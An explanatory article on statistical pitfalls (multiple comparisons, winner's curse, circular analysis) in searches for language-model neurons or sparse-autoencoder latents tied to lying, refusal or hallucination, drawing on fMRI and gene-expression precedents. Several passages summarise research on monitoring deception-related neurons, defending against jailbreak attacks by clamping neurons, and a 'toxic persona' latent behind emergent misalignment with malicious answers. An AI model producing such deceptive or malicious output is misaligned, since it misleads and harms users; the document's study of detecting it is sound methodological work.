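# Selection bias and multiple comparisons in searches for neurons that discriminate behaviours

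## How researchers search a model for neurons linked to a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It contains hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every token the model processes. Some neurons are more active when the model behaves in a particular way, and many researchers have looked for neurons linked to lying, refusing a request, or hallucinating (stating things that are false or unsupported). They usually score every neuron on a set of labelled examples and report those with the highest scores.

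This method has two statistical problems. The first is the multiple comparisons problem: when a researcher tests many neurons, some score well by chance even though their activations are unrelated to the behaviour. The second is selection bias, or the winner's curse: a neuron picked for its high score is usually less strongly linked to the behaviour than the score indicates. Both problems are worst when there are many neurons and few examples, as is normal in this kind of work.

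### Neurons, latents and the reasons for looking

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a feedforward block processes each token separately. The feedforward block expands the token's representation into a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result. Each number in the longer list is the activation of one neuron. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about four billion parameters, has 34 layers with 10,240 feedforward neurons each, or 348,160 in all. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) searched these neurons in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) count 1,060,864 neurons in a model with seven billion parameters, because they treat two of the matrices in the feedforward block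 as separate sets of neurons.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers search the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a separate network that rebuilds a layer's activations from many learned features, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. For Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 239,616 neurons and 425,984 latents, with one SAE per layer. It isn't settled whether latents are better to search than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that sets of neurons could account for a model's grammar as compactly as sets of latents could. The choice doesn't affect the statistics, because a latent also has one value per token and the search runs in the same way.

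If a few neurons were reliably linked to lying, a developer could monitor them while the model runs, or alter them to change what it does. Zhao and colleagues, for example, identified neurons that are more active on harmful requests and held them at the level they normally reach on such requests. Attacks designed to get round the model's refusals then succeeded at most 2.0% of the time on average. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o. Pushing the model towards it produced malicious answers, and pushing misaligned versions of the model away from it suppressed such answers.

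### From labelled examples to a ranked list

Researchers start with two sets of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. Sometimes the sets differ in their input. Zhao and colleagues, for example, took 200 harmful prompts from one public collection and 200 benign ones from another. Sometimes the sets differ in the instruction given to the model. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told a model to be either honest or deceptive about the same factual statements. Neither design isolates the behaviour completely. The harmful and benign prompts also differ in subject and wording, and the honest and deceptive conditions differ in the words of the instruction, so a unit that reacts to the word "dishonest" could look like a unit for lying.

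The researcher then runs the model on every example and records the activations. Each neuron has an activation at every token, so the researcher has to reduce these to one number per neuron per example. One option is to use the activation at the last token of the prompt, where attention can gather information from all the earlier tokens. Another is to average over the tokens of the response, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) does to capture an effect across the whole answer. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared the two approaches on SAE latents and found the same ordering of conditions under both, but only the last token separated the conditions cleanly from their baselines. Trying both approaches and keeping the better one is effectively running two searches.

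Whichever option the researcher picks, a 300-token answer counts as one example, not 300, because its tokens all come from the same source. Below, n is the number of independent examples in each class, meaning examples that share no prompt, document or other source.

The remaining data form a table with a row for each example and a column for each neuron. The researcher computes a discrimination score for every column, sorts the columns by score, and keeps the top k. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), a search for neurons that distinguish original prose from AI-written prose, kept the top 500 of 98,304. Zhao and colleagues kept 1,000 or 2,500, after applying filters that included a significance test. Without any filter, this method always returns k neurons, even if the model contains none of the kind wanted.

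Other studies use a cut-off instead. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) accept a neuron if its difference between harmful and harmless queries is more than two standard deviations above the average difference in its layer. This has much the same weakness as a quota. If the differences in a layer follow a bell curve, about 2% of its neurons will pass even if all the differences are noise.

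### Four scores

A study might measure one neuron's activation on 20 examples of lying and 20 of honest answers. The mean activation is m₁ = 1.4 on the lies and m₀ = 1.0 on the honest answers, and the standard deviations s₁ and s₀ are both 0.5. The table gives the four common scores for this neuron with 20 examples per class, and then with 200 per class and the same means and standard deviations.

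| Score | Formula | n = 20 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | m₁ − m₀ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Welch's t | (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀) | 2.53 | 8.0 |
| Cohen's d | (m₁ − m₀) / s_pooled | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AUROC | share of (lie, honest) pairs in which the lie has the higher activation | about 0.71 | about 0.71 |

The mean difference is the simplest of these measures and the most easily distorted. Some neurons have much larger activations than others, so a gap of 0.4 may be large for one neuron and trivial for another. A single extreme example can also create a gap. Liang and colleagues give this as their reason for also computing Cohen's d, but they accept a neuron that passes on either measure, so an outlier can still cause a neuron to be selected.

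Cohen's d divides the gap by the typical spread within a class. The pooled standard deviation is

s_pooled = √( [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2) ),

and d = 0.8 means that the two averages lie 0.8 of a standard deviation apart. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary. He also notes that d runs slightly high in small samples. The standard correction, Hedges' g, multiplies it by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₀) − 9), which for 20 examples per class takes off about 2%. That correction is for a neuron someone had in mind beforehand. It does nothing about the much larger error that comes from picking the winner out of a crowd.

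Welch's t divides the gap by its standard error, the amount by which the gap would typically vary from one sample to another. This is why t grows with the number of examples while d stays put. With n examples in each class the pooled variance is just the average of s₁² and s₀², so the denominator of t becomes s_pooled × √(2/n), and therefore

d = t × √(2/n).

A t of 4 corresponds to d = 1.26 when n is 20 and to d = 0.4 when n is 200. Within one study n is the same for every neuron, so ranking by t and ranking by d give the same list. When n differs between studies, comparing neurons by t can give very different results from comparing them by d.

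AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses only the order of the activations. To calculate it, researchers pair every lie with every honest answer (400 pairs here) and count the pairs in which the lie has the higher activation, with ties counted as half. This count is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, and AUROC is U divided by the number of pairs, n₁ × n₀. A value of 0.5 means the neuron does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. If activations in both classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Under that assumption, d = 0.8, which counts as a "large" effect, gives an AUROC of 0.71, so the honest answer still has the higher activation in 29% of pairs.

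Converting d to a probability is less safe when the data are skewed, as SAE latent activations are, because most latents are zero most of the time. In simulations, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026, *Not normal*) found that d itself performed well on skewed data but that probabilities derived from it could be badly biased. It is better to calculate the probability directly by counting the pairs.

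### Null hypotheses and p-values

A researcher who gets t = 2.53 will want to know whether chance could have produced it. The null hypothesis for a neuron is that, across the whole population of inputs from which the examples came, its average activation is the same with and without the behaviour. A neuron whose activation has no relation to the behaviour is a null neuron. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions were true. For t = 2.53 with 20 examples per class, the p-value is about 0.016.

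This does not mean that the neuron has a 1.6% chance of being null. The calculation assumes that the neuron is null, so it can't give the probability that it is. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list this as a common misreading. They also stress that the calculation assumes nobody chose the result for presentation because its p-value was small. Anyone who ranks 348,160 neurons and quotes the p-value of the best one violates that assumption.

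### Four claims that need different evidence

A sentence such as "we found neurons for lying" can mean several things.

The weakest claim is that some neuron in the model discriminates between lies and honest answers, without specifying which one. To support it, a researcher has to show that the scores as a whole are better than a search of that size would produce by chance.

The claim that a particular neuron discriminates, such as neuron 4,146 in layer 16, is stronger than the claim that some neurons do. It can be false even when the weaker claim is true, because a ranking may include both neurons that discriminate and neurons that scored well by chance. Supporting it requires testing that neuron with a correction for all the others the researcher examined, or testing it on new examples.

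A search may also report how well a neuron discriminates, for example d = 1.5 or an AUROC of 0.86. Even if the neuron does discriminate the behaviour, this figure can be far too high if it comes from the same examples used to rank the neuron at the top. Effect size is also easy to confuse with statistical significance. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which looks for neurons tied to personality traits, requires an absolute d above 0.8 and calls this criterion "Effect Size (Statistical Significance)". If its examples are treated as two groups of 1,000, d = 0.8 gives a t of about 18, so the confusion matters little for any one neuron. With five examples per class, the same d gives a t of 1.3, which is not statistically significant.

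Finally, a study may claim that the neuron causes the behaviour, which no discrimination score can establish. A neuron that tracks the length of an answer will separate lies from honest answers if the lies are longer, but changing it need not make the model more honest. Evidence of causation has to come from intervention, such as ablation (setting the activation to zero or to a reference value) or steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction), with the same intervention applied to randomly chosen neurons for comparison. Wang and colleagues separated ranking from causal testing. They first ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation on 44 prompts rose after training on bad advice. They then steered the model with each of 1,000 candidates and kept the 10 that controlled misalignment most strongly.

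A null result from ablating one neuron is weak evidence that the neuron plays no part in a behaviour, because other neurons can compensate for its loss. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, identified six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Ablating all six shifted the probability of the model's preferred next token by 0.42 on average, while ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Ablating any one of the six alone had almost no effect.

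Researchers rarely say which claim they are making. One exception is *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), which picks out features from 16,384 SAE latents, calls the result "an in-sample exploration" and reports no p-values.

### A model with 100,000 neurons

Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons, of which 100 are more active when it lies, each with a true effect size of d = 0.8. The other 99,900 have a true d of 0. A researcher tries to find the 100 using n independent examples of lying and n of honest answers. Each neuron's activations are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation in both classes.

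By the formula above, the t of a real neuron scatters around 0.8 × √(n/2), which is about 2.5 with 20 examples per class, 4 with 50 and 8 with 200. The t of a null neuron scatters around zero. The standard deviation is about 1 in every case.

Neurons in real models often don't divide cleanly into a few that discriminate a behaviour and many that don't. Zhao and colleagues report that harmful and benign prompts differ statistically on almost every neuron. In that case, the harder problem is finding a difference that is related to harm.

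The example also wrongly treats neurons as independent of one another. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection. Correlation doesn't change the average number of null neurons above a given cut-off. But correlated neurons tend to pass the cut-off together, so the number in any one study can be much further from that average.

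## What chance alone produces when many neurons are tested on few examples

Suppose that all 100,000 neurons in the example model are null neurons, meaning that none has anything to do with lying. One of them will still rank first in the search. How good it looks depends mostly on how many neurons and examples the researcher used.

### Counting the false positives

When a neuron is null and the assumptions of the test hold, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Out of 100,000 null neurons, about 5,000 will therefore have a p-value below 0.05, and about 100 will have one below 0.001. Using more examples shrinks the difference required for a null neuron to pass, but it doesn't reduce these counts, because the p-value already accounts for sample size.

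Geneticists met this problem before AI researchers did, when microarrays let them measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Statisticians had worked out a theory of multiple testing in the 1960s, but *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates*, a textbook chapter, notes that "multiple" then meant between 2 and perhaps 20 tests. In their lecture course *Analysis of Microarray Data*, Baggerly and Coombes (2004) simulated 10,000 genes in two groups of ten samples, drawing every value from the same normal distribution so that no gene had a real difference between the groups. They expected 500 genes with p below 0.05 and 100 with p below 0.01, and got 505 and 109.

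The same thing happens with data that aren't simulated. Hartman, in *Dead Salmons of Interpretability*, an interactive notebook, repeatedly splits a dataset of cars into two random groups and runs a t-test on every numeric feature. Any significant difference between the groups is false by construction, and significant differences keep turning up. (The salmon is a real one: a standard analysis of brain scans once found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, the story with which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) opens.)

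It doesn't take many tests to make at least one false positive very likely. If a researcher runs m independent tests on null neurons and uses a threshold of α, each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, and all of them avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m. The probability of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^m.

With α = 0.05, the probability of at least one false positive is 5% for one test, 51% for 14 tests and 99.4% for 100. With 100,000 tests, a false positive is practically certain even at α = 0.001. Reducing the probability to 5% would require an α of about 0.0000005. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold in this way.

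Few people who search for neurons publish this arithmetic. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, warns that a researcher with 32,000 SAE latents might find hundreds that seem to track positive or negative sentiment, most of them false. If anything, "hundreds" is too low, since about 1,600 would pass p < 0.05 even if none of the 32,000 tracked sentiment.

### How large the best null score is

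Most studies report a top neuron and its score rather than a count, so it helps to know what score the top null neuron gets. A convenient benchmark is the score that one null neuron in 100,000 exceeds, because a search of 100,000 null neurons will find one above it on average.

For 10 examples per class, the level is d = 2.71. One in 100,000 is a p-value of 0.00001, or 0.000005 in each tail if the researcher counts neurons that are either more or less active on lies. With 10 examples per class, t has 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 degrees of freedom, and 0.000005 of the area under that t distribution is above 6.06. Converting with d = t × √(2/n) gives 6.06 × 0.447 = 2.71.

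The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes. Its last column has the value of d that the best null neuron exceeds in 5% of searches if the neurons are independent.

| Examples per class | t exceeded by 1 null neuron in 100,000 | The same level as d | d exceeded by the best null neuron in 5% of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.06 | 2.71 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 5.09 | 1.61 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 4.66 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
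| 100 | 4.53 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 4.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.43 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

By convention, d = 0.8 counts as a large effect, but with 20 examples per class the best null neuron will typically show twice that. A neuron with d = 1.5 from such a search is therefore slightly weaker than the best one typically found by chance. The best null neuron's typical d falls below 0.8, the true effect of the real neurons in the running example, only when there are somewhere between 50 and 100 examples per class.

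Very small samples do badly for two reasons. Averages over few examples vary a lot, and the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation in the denominator of d from the same few examples. Among 100,000 neurons, some will happen to have activations that are unusually close together within each class, and the small denominator then turns an ordinary gap between the class averages into a very large d. If the researcher knew the true standard deviations, the level for 10 examples per class would be about 2.0 instead of 2.7. From about 100 examples per class upwards, the error in the estimated standard deviation hardly matters, and the level is roughly 6.2/√n.

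The chance level depends less on the number of neurons than on the number of examples. With 20 examples per class, it is 1.37 for a search of 10,000 neurons, 1.61 for 100,000 and 1.84 for a million. Doubling the examples to 40 per class lowers the level for 100,000 neurons from 1.61 to 1.06. Searching one layer instead of ten therefore helps a little but doesn't solve the problem.

If the researcher looks only for neurons that are more active on lies, the expected count at each threshold halves, and the levels fall slightly, to 2.6, 0.62 and 0.19 for 10, 100 and 1,000 examples per class.

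### Perfect separation by chance

The table assumes that activations follow a normal distribution even in the far tails, where that assumption is least reliable. Baggerly and Coombes make this objection to very small p-values in general. Trusting such p-values requires either a great many samples or almost perfectly normal data, and both are unlikely. Activations of SAE latents are far from normal.

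Calculating the chance that a null neuron separates two classes perfectly requires no assumption about the distribution of its activations. When five lies and five honest answers are sorted by a neuron's activation, there are 252 ways to choose which five places belong to the lies. If the neuron is null and no two activations are equal, all 252 are equally likely. The lies fill the top five places in one of these arrangements and the bottom five in another. In both cases a single threshold separates the classes perfectly, and the AUROC is 1 or 0. The probability of perfect separation is therefore 2/252, or 1 in 126.

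About 790 of the 100,000 null neurons will therefore perfectly separate five lies from five honest answers. With 10 examples per class, there are 184,756 arrangements, and the expected number of perfect null neurons is 1.08. With 20 per class, about one is expected in a million searches. The argument also holds for latents with many zeros, because ties can only make perfect separation rarer.

Results that fall a little short of perfect are far more common. Ben-Dor, Friedman and Yakhini, in *Overabundance Analysis and Class Discovery in Gene Expression Data*, score each gene by the number of samples that the best possible threshold puts in the wrong class. They work out the chance distribution of this score by treating the sorted labels as a path that goes up one step for one class and down one step for the other. For two classes of n examples, and for any number of errors s below n/2, their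 approach gives the share of null neurons with s errors or fewer as

2 × C(2n, s) / C(2n, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With s = 0 this is the 2/252 above.

With five examples per class, about 7,900 null neurons make at most one error in ten, and about 36% of all null neurons make at most two, which is at least 80% accuracy. With 10 per class, about 22 null neurons reach 95% accuracy and about 200 reach 90%. With 20 per class, about one null neuron is expected to get at least 35 of the 40 examples right, or 87.5%. With 100 per class, the best null neuron still reaches about 67%.

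Perfectly separating five examples of one behaviour from five of another would be decent evidence for a neuron that someone had named in advance (p = 0.008). The same result is close to worthless for a neuron picked as the best in a search, because hundreds of null neurons would have done just as well. The right comparison is the best score that chance would produce over the whole search, including every neuron the researcher looked at and discarded.

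### A surplus over chance, and what correlation does to it

In a search with 10 examples per class, one neuron that separates the classes perfectly is unremarkable, but 500 would be hard to explain by chance. Ben-Dor and colleagues apply this reasoning to genes by counting those that separate two classes well and comparing the count with what randomly shuffled labels would give. A large surplus, which they call overabundance, supports the claim that some genes differ between the classes, even when nobody can tell which ones.

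Baggerly and Coombes found a surplus of this kind in real data. They tested 42,129 genes in ten samples of normal prostate tissue and ten of prostate cancer. Chance alone would put about 2,106 genes below p = 0.05, but they found 6,316. Nobody could tell from this count which of the 6,316 genes truly differed between the two tissues, but it would be hard to argue that none did.

A surplus is easy to see when thousands of genes differ, but much harder to see in the running example, where only 100 of 100,000 neurons do. With 20 examples per class, about 69 of the 100 real neurons pass p < 0.05, along with 4,995 null ones. The total is 5,064, compared with the 5,000 expected in a model with no real neurons. Even if all the neurons were independent, the count would vary between searches with a standard deviation of 69, so a surplus of 64 is too small to show that the model has any real neurons.

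The count is even less reliable because neurons aren't independent. If the 100,000 null neurons were independent, the number of false positives at p < 0.001 would almost always lie between 70 and 130. Suppose instead, as an extreme case, that they were 100 groups of 1,000 exact copies. Each neuron would still have a 0.1% chance of passing, so the expected number of false positives would still be 100. But copies pass or fail together, so a researcher would find nothing in about 90% of searches and 1,000 neurons at once in nearly all the rest.

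*Variance of the number of false discoveries* (Owen, 2005) points out that the expected number of false discoveries is easy to calculate, but dependence between the tests greatly affects how much the number varies, so a variance formula that assumes independence is inadequate. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) similarly reports that weak dependence can change the variance of the share of discoveries that are false, even when it doesn't change the average share in the limit of many tests.

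Weak correlations between neurons can make the count much more variable, as exact copies do. Let r be the correlation between one neuron passing the threshold and another passing it, averaged over all pairs. The standard deviation of the count is then √(1 + (m − 1)r) times what it would be under independence. With m = 100,000 and r = 0.001, a correlation too small to notice in any single pair, that factor is about 10, so a count with a mean of 100 has a standard deviation of about 100 instead of 10.

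The prostate data may show a trace of this. When Baggerly and Coombes shuffled the labels once, so that any differences between the groups should have been due to chance, 2,257 genes passed p < 0.05. That is only 7% more than expected, but it is more than three standard deviations too many if genes are independent. Correlation between genes would explain the excess. So would a shuffle that put more of the cancer samples in one group than in the other, which they suggest as the reason for a small bulge in the shuffled p-values. I wouldn't put much weight on one shuffle either way.

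For neurons, the most likely source of clusters is an accidental difference between the two sets of examples. Suppose the 20 lies happen to be slightly longer than the 20 honest answers. Every neuron whose activation depends on length, possibly thousands of them, will then score well. These high scores all come from one coincidence, but a researcher might mistake them for strong confirmation.

Correlation between neurons usually helps the researcher by lowering the best null score, because the search contains fewer distinct neurons than it seems to. In the case with 100 groups of copies and 20 examples per class, the best null neuron typically reaches about d = 0.86, not 1.61. But the number of distinct neurons in a real model is hard to know, and a researcher who assumes it is small can justify almost any top-scoring neuron.

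### Comparisons that never reach the paper

In all the counts so far, m is the number of neurons. The real number of comparisons is usually larger, because researchers make choices along the way and try some of the alternatives.

The simplest case is a search across layers. A researcher who searches all 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, finds the best results in layer 16 and reports only that layer will seem to have tested only 10,240 neurons. At p < 0.0001, chance would produce about one false positive among those, so five would look impressive. But chance would produce about 35 across the whole model, and the layer with the most will often have several.

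A researcher's other choices multiply the number of searches. Trying three ways of reducing the tokens to one number (the last token of the prompt, the average over the response, the maximum over the response), two discrimination scores, and four sets of prompts makes 24 versions of the search. Suppose each version has a 5% chance of producing a publishable result from noise alone. If the versions were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. They aren't independent, since d and AUROC computed on the same activations will mostly favour the same neurons, so the true chance is between 5% and 71%. Adding a prompt set raises the chance more than adding a score does.

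The best d rises much less. With 20 examples per class, the d that one null neuron exceeds would rise from 1.6 to only about 1.9, even if all 24 versions were completely independent searches. Trying many versions mainly undermines claims that barely pass a threshold, such as "more neurons passed than we would expect by chance" at p = 0.04.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a multiple comparisons problem arises whenever the details of an analysis depend on the data, because other data would have led the researcher to a different analysis. This can happen even when the researcher is not cheating and runs only one analysis. One of their examples concerns differences in maths skills between supporters of different parties. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), an economics student who wrote in about this example listed some of the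 possible findings, such as an effect for men but not women, or the reverse. A researcher may test only one of these, but would have tested another if the data had suggested it. The post's title extends the argument to data processing, where researchers searching for neurons have much of their freedom. They have to decide which answers count as lies, whether to drop the ambiguous ones, and what to do about an example with an extreme activation. Each decision is defensible on its own, but if the researcher makes it after seeing which neurons rank highest, it should be counted among the comparisons.

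A careful study has to fix many such settings, as Enkhbayar's search shows. Enkhbayar used layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Out of 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and ranked them by their weights in a logistic regression, which also has a setting for how strongly to penalise large weights. Someone else could reasonably have picked another layer, 1,000 latents or a different penalty.

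Enkhbayar's filter makes the search smaller without making null latents more likely to pass a later test, because it selects latents only by how active they are and ignores whether the review was positive or negative. If all the latents were null, about 26 of the 512 selected would be expected to pass p < 0.05, compared with about 1,600 of the full set. The drawback is that the filter misses any latent that matters but is rarely active. It would also introduce selection bias if the researcher tried keeping 256, 512 and 1,024 latents and then chose the number that gave the most appealing list.

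Outsiders can rarely tell how many versions of a search a researcher tried, so counting only the neurons in the published search gives a minimum for the number expected to pass by chance.

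## Why the top-ranked neurons look stronger than they are

Suppose again that 100 of the 100,000 neurons have a true effect of d = 0.8. Even when a search finds one of them, the score that put it near the top usually exaggerates its effect. In any one sample, what the researcher gets for each neuron is

estimate = true effect + error.

Estimation errors roughly cancel out across all neurons. But a neuron can have a high estimate because its true effect is large or because its error is positive, so a researcher who keeps only the highest estimates also keeps mostly positive errors. This effect, called the winner's curse, can occur even when every estimate is calculated correctly from the data.

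### The size of the overestimate

Let d be a neuron's true effect, c the estimate it needs in order to be selected, and σ the standard error of its estimate, which for Cohen's d is about √(2/n). If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate equals d + σZ, where Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The neuron passes when Z is greater than

a = (c − d)/σ,

which is the distance from the true effect to the cut-off in standard errors. The average of Z in the cases where it exceeds a is

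E[Z | Z > a] = (∫ₐ^∞ zφ(z) dz) / (1 − Φ(a)) = φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point, so 1 − Φ(a) is the neuron's chance of passing. The integral equals φ(a) because the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z). Multiplying by σ and adding d gives

E[estimate | estimate > c] = d + σφ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)).

The second term is the winner's curse, and it is always positive.

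With 20 examples per class and a threshold of p < 0.001, a neuron passes only if its estimated d is at least 1.13. For a real neuron, σ = 0.316 and a = 1.04, so φ(a) = 0.232 and 1 − Φ(a) = 0.149. The average estimate among real neurons that pass is 0.8 + 0.316 × 0.232/0.149, or 1.29. The exact figure is about 1.33, because the researcher also estimates the standard deviation. With 100 examples per class, the cut-off falls to 0.47, nearly every real neuron passes, and the second term shrinks to 0.004.

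*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) gives a general proof that the overestimate grows with the standard error and the cut-off, and shrinks as the true effect grows. Keeping the top k neurons also sets a cut-off, at the score of the kth-ranked neuron.

### What happens to the winners on new examples

The table applies a threshold of p < 0.001 to the running example. The last column gives the average effect the selected neurons would show on fresh examples. An effect counts as positive if it has the same direction as in the search, for example if a neuron that was more active on honest answers is more active on them again.

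| Examples per class | Size of d needed to pass | Null neurons passing | Real neurons passing | Average size of d in the search | Average d on fresh examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 100 | 4 | 1.96 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 1.13 | 100 | 17 | 1.25 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 100 | 73 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 100 | 99 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

With 10 examples per class, all 104 selected neurons have an apparent effect more than twice the size conventionally called "large". On fresh examples, the 100 null neurons average zero and the four real ones average 0.8, so the whole list averages 4 × 0.8/104, or 0.03. In the search, the four real neurons average about 2.05 and the null neurons 1.96, so the scores are almost no help in finding the real ones.

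With 100 examples per class, the real neurons have a measured effect of about 0.81 in the search, very close to their true effect. The list's average effect still falls by 40% on fresh examples because half the neurons on it are null, and those averaged 0.51 in the search. More examples wouldn't raise the fresh average much above 0.40, since about 100 null neurons pass p < 0.001 at any sample size.

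Confidence intervals don't fix this. Any neuron with p < 0.001 has a 95% interval that excludes zero. With 20 examples per class, 117 neurons pass that threshold and 100 of them have a true effect of zero, so at least 85% of the 117 intervals miss the true effect. Real effects have the same problem in a milder form. Van Zwet and Cator proved that when a study has less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the 95% interval around a significant result contains the true effect less than 95% of the time.

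### Overestimation without multiple comparisons

The winner's curse and the multiple comparisons problem usually occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose a researcher tests a single neuron, named in advance, with a true d of 0.8 and 20 examples per class, and publishes the result only if p is below 0.05. Although there is only one comparison and the effect is real, the published estimates will average just under 1.0, because estimates too far below 0.8 go unpublished. A researcher who tests 100,000 neurons and publishes every estimate has a huge multiple comparisons problem but no selection bias, at least until a reader picks out the highest one.

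This is why correcting for multiple comparisons makes the estimates of effect size worse, even though it gives better evidence that a neuron is real. With 20 examples per class, a neuron needs an observed d of about 1.9 to pass the Bonferroni threshold. Only about one search in five would find any of the 100 real neurons, and a real neuron that passed would appear to have an effect more than twice its true size. By comparison, the real neurons that passed at p < 0.001 had an average d of 1.33.

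For the list as a whole, though, a stricter threshold can reduce the overestimate. With 100 examples per class, Bonferroni removes practically all the null neurons and keeps about two-thirds of the real ones. The survivors' average d is 0.88 in the search and 0.80 on fresh examples, a much smaller drop than the one from 0.66 to 0.40. A real neuron that passes now has a higher expected score, 0.88 instead of 0.81, but the null neurons, which had much larger errors, are gone. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* found a similar effect in real genetic data on body-mass index and heart disease, with substantially less bias among variants selected at p < 5 × 10⁻¹¹ than at the usual 5 × 10⁻⁸.

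### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued about this problem in 2009, over data structured much like a table of neuron activations. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels, often in fewer than 30 people. Researchers would find the voxels that responded to something and then measure how strongly they responded.

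*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, calls this practice circular, or double dipping, when the same data are used for both steps and the selection affects the result. The first demonstration used scans of people judging either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scans, the team selected every voxel in one brain region that distinguished any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then took the apparent precaution of training a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and testing it on the even-numbered runs. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy.

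The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. Splitting the data into odd and even runs didn't prevent this, because the team had already used the even runs to choose voxels that happened to behave consistently in both halves. When they chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had therefore exaggerated a real effect of object kind and produced a spurious effect of task, and the two could not be told apart from the inflated accuracies.

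A researcher might rank neurons on 40 examples, then train a lie detector on the top 50 neurons, using 30 of the same examples for training and 10 for testing. This is a mistake because the test examples helped choose the neurons.

The second demonstration shows that the bias remains even after a proper correction for multiple comparisons. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels with four conditions, A to D, and made a block of 100 voxels respond equally to A and B and not at all to C or D. They located the block by comparing A with D, holding the probability of any false positive to 5%, and then compared A with B inside it. Although the true difference was zero, the block responded significantly more to A than to B in 20 of 100 simulations at p < 0.05, and in 9 of them at p < 0.01. The search had found a truly active region, but the voxels it selected around the edges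 tended to be those where noise had raised the response to A.

The team read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. A single circular analysis was enough to count, even if the paper's main claim didn't depend on it, so 42% isn't the share of papers that were wrong. The team also couldn't measure how large the distortions were. Still, peer review at good journals didn't reliably catch the problem. One reason may be that circularity, which the team called "the error that beautifies results", makes results look so good.

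### The dispute over "voodoo correlations"

The more heated argument concerned correlations between brain activity and personality. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, first titled "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that many published correlations were higher than the measurements should allow. Random error in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate. If a personality questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and an fMRI measure a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.74. Many studies reported higher correlations, including one of 0.96.

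Vul and colleagues asked how researchers had calculated the correlations in 55 articles, and got answers for 53. In 28 of those, the researchers had picked voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Most of the highest correlations came from these 28 articles. To show that this method can produce strong correlations between unrelated things, Vul and colleagues compared temperatures at a weather station in Alaska with 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days. They kept the stocks with the strongest correlations and got an average of −0.87.

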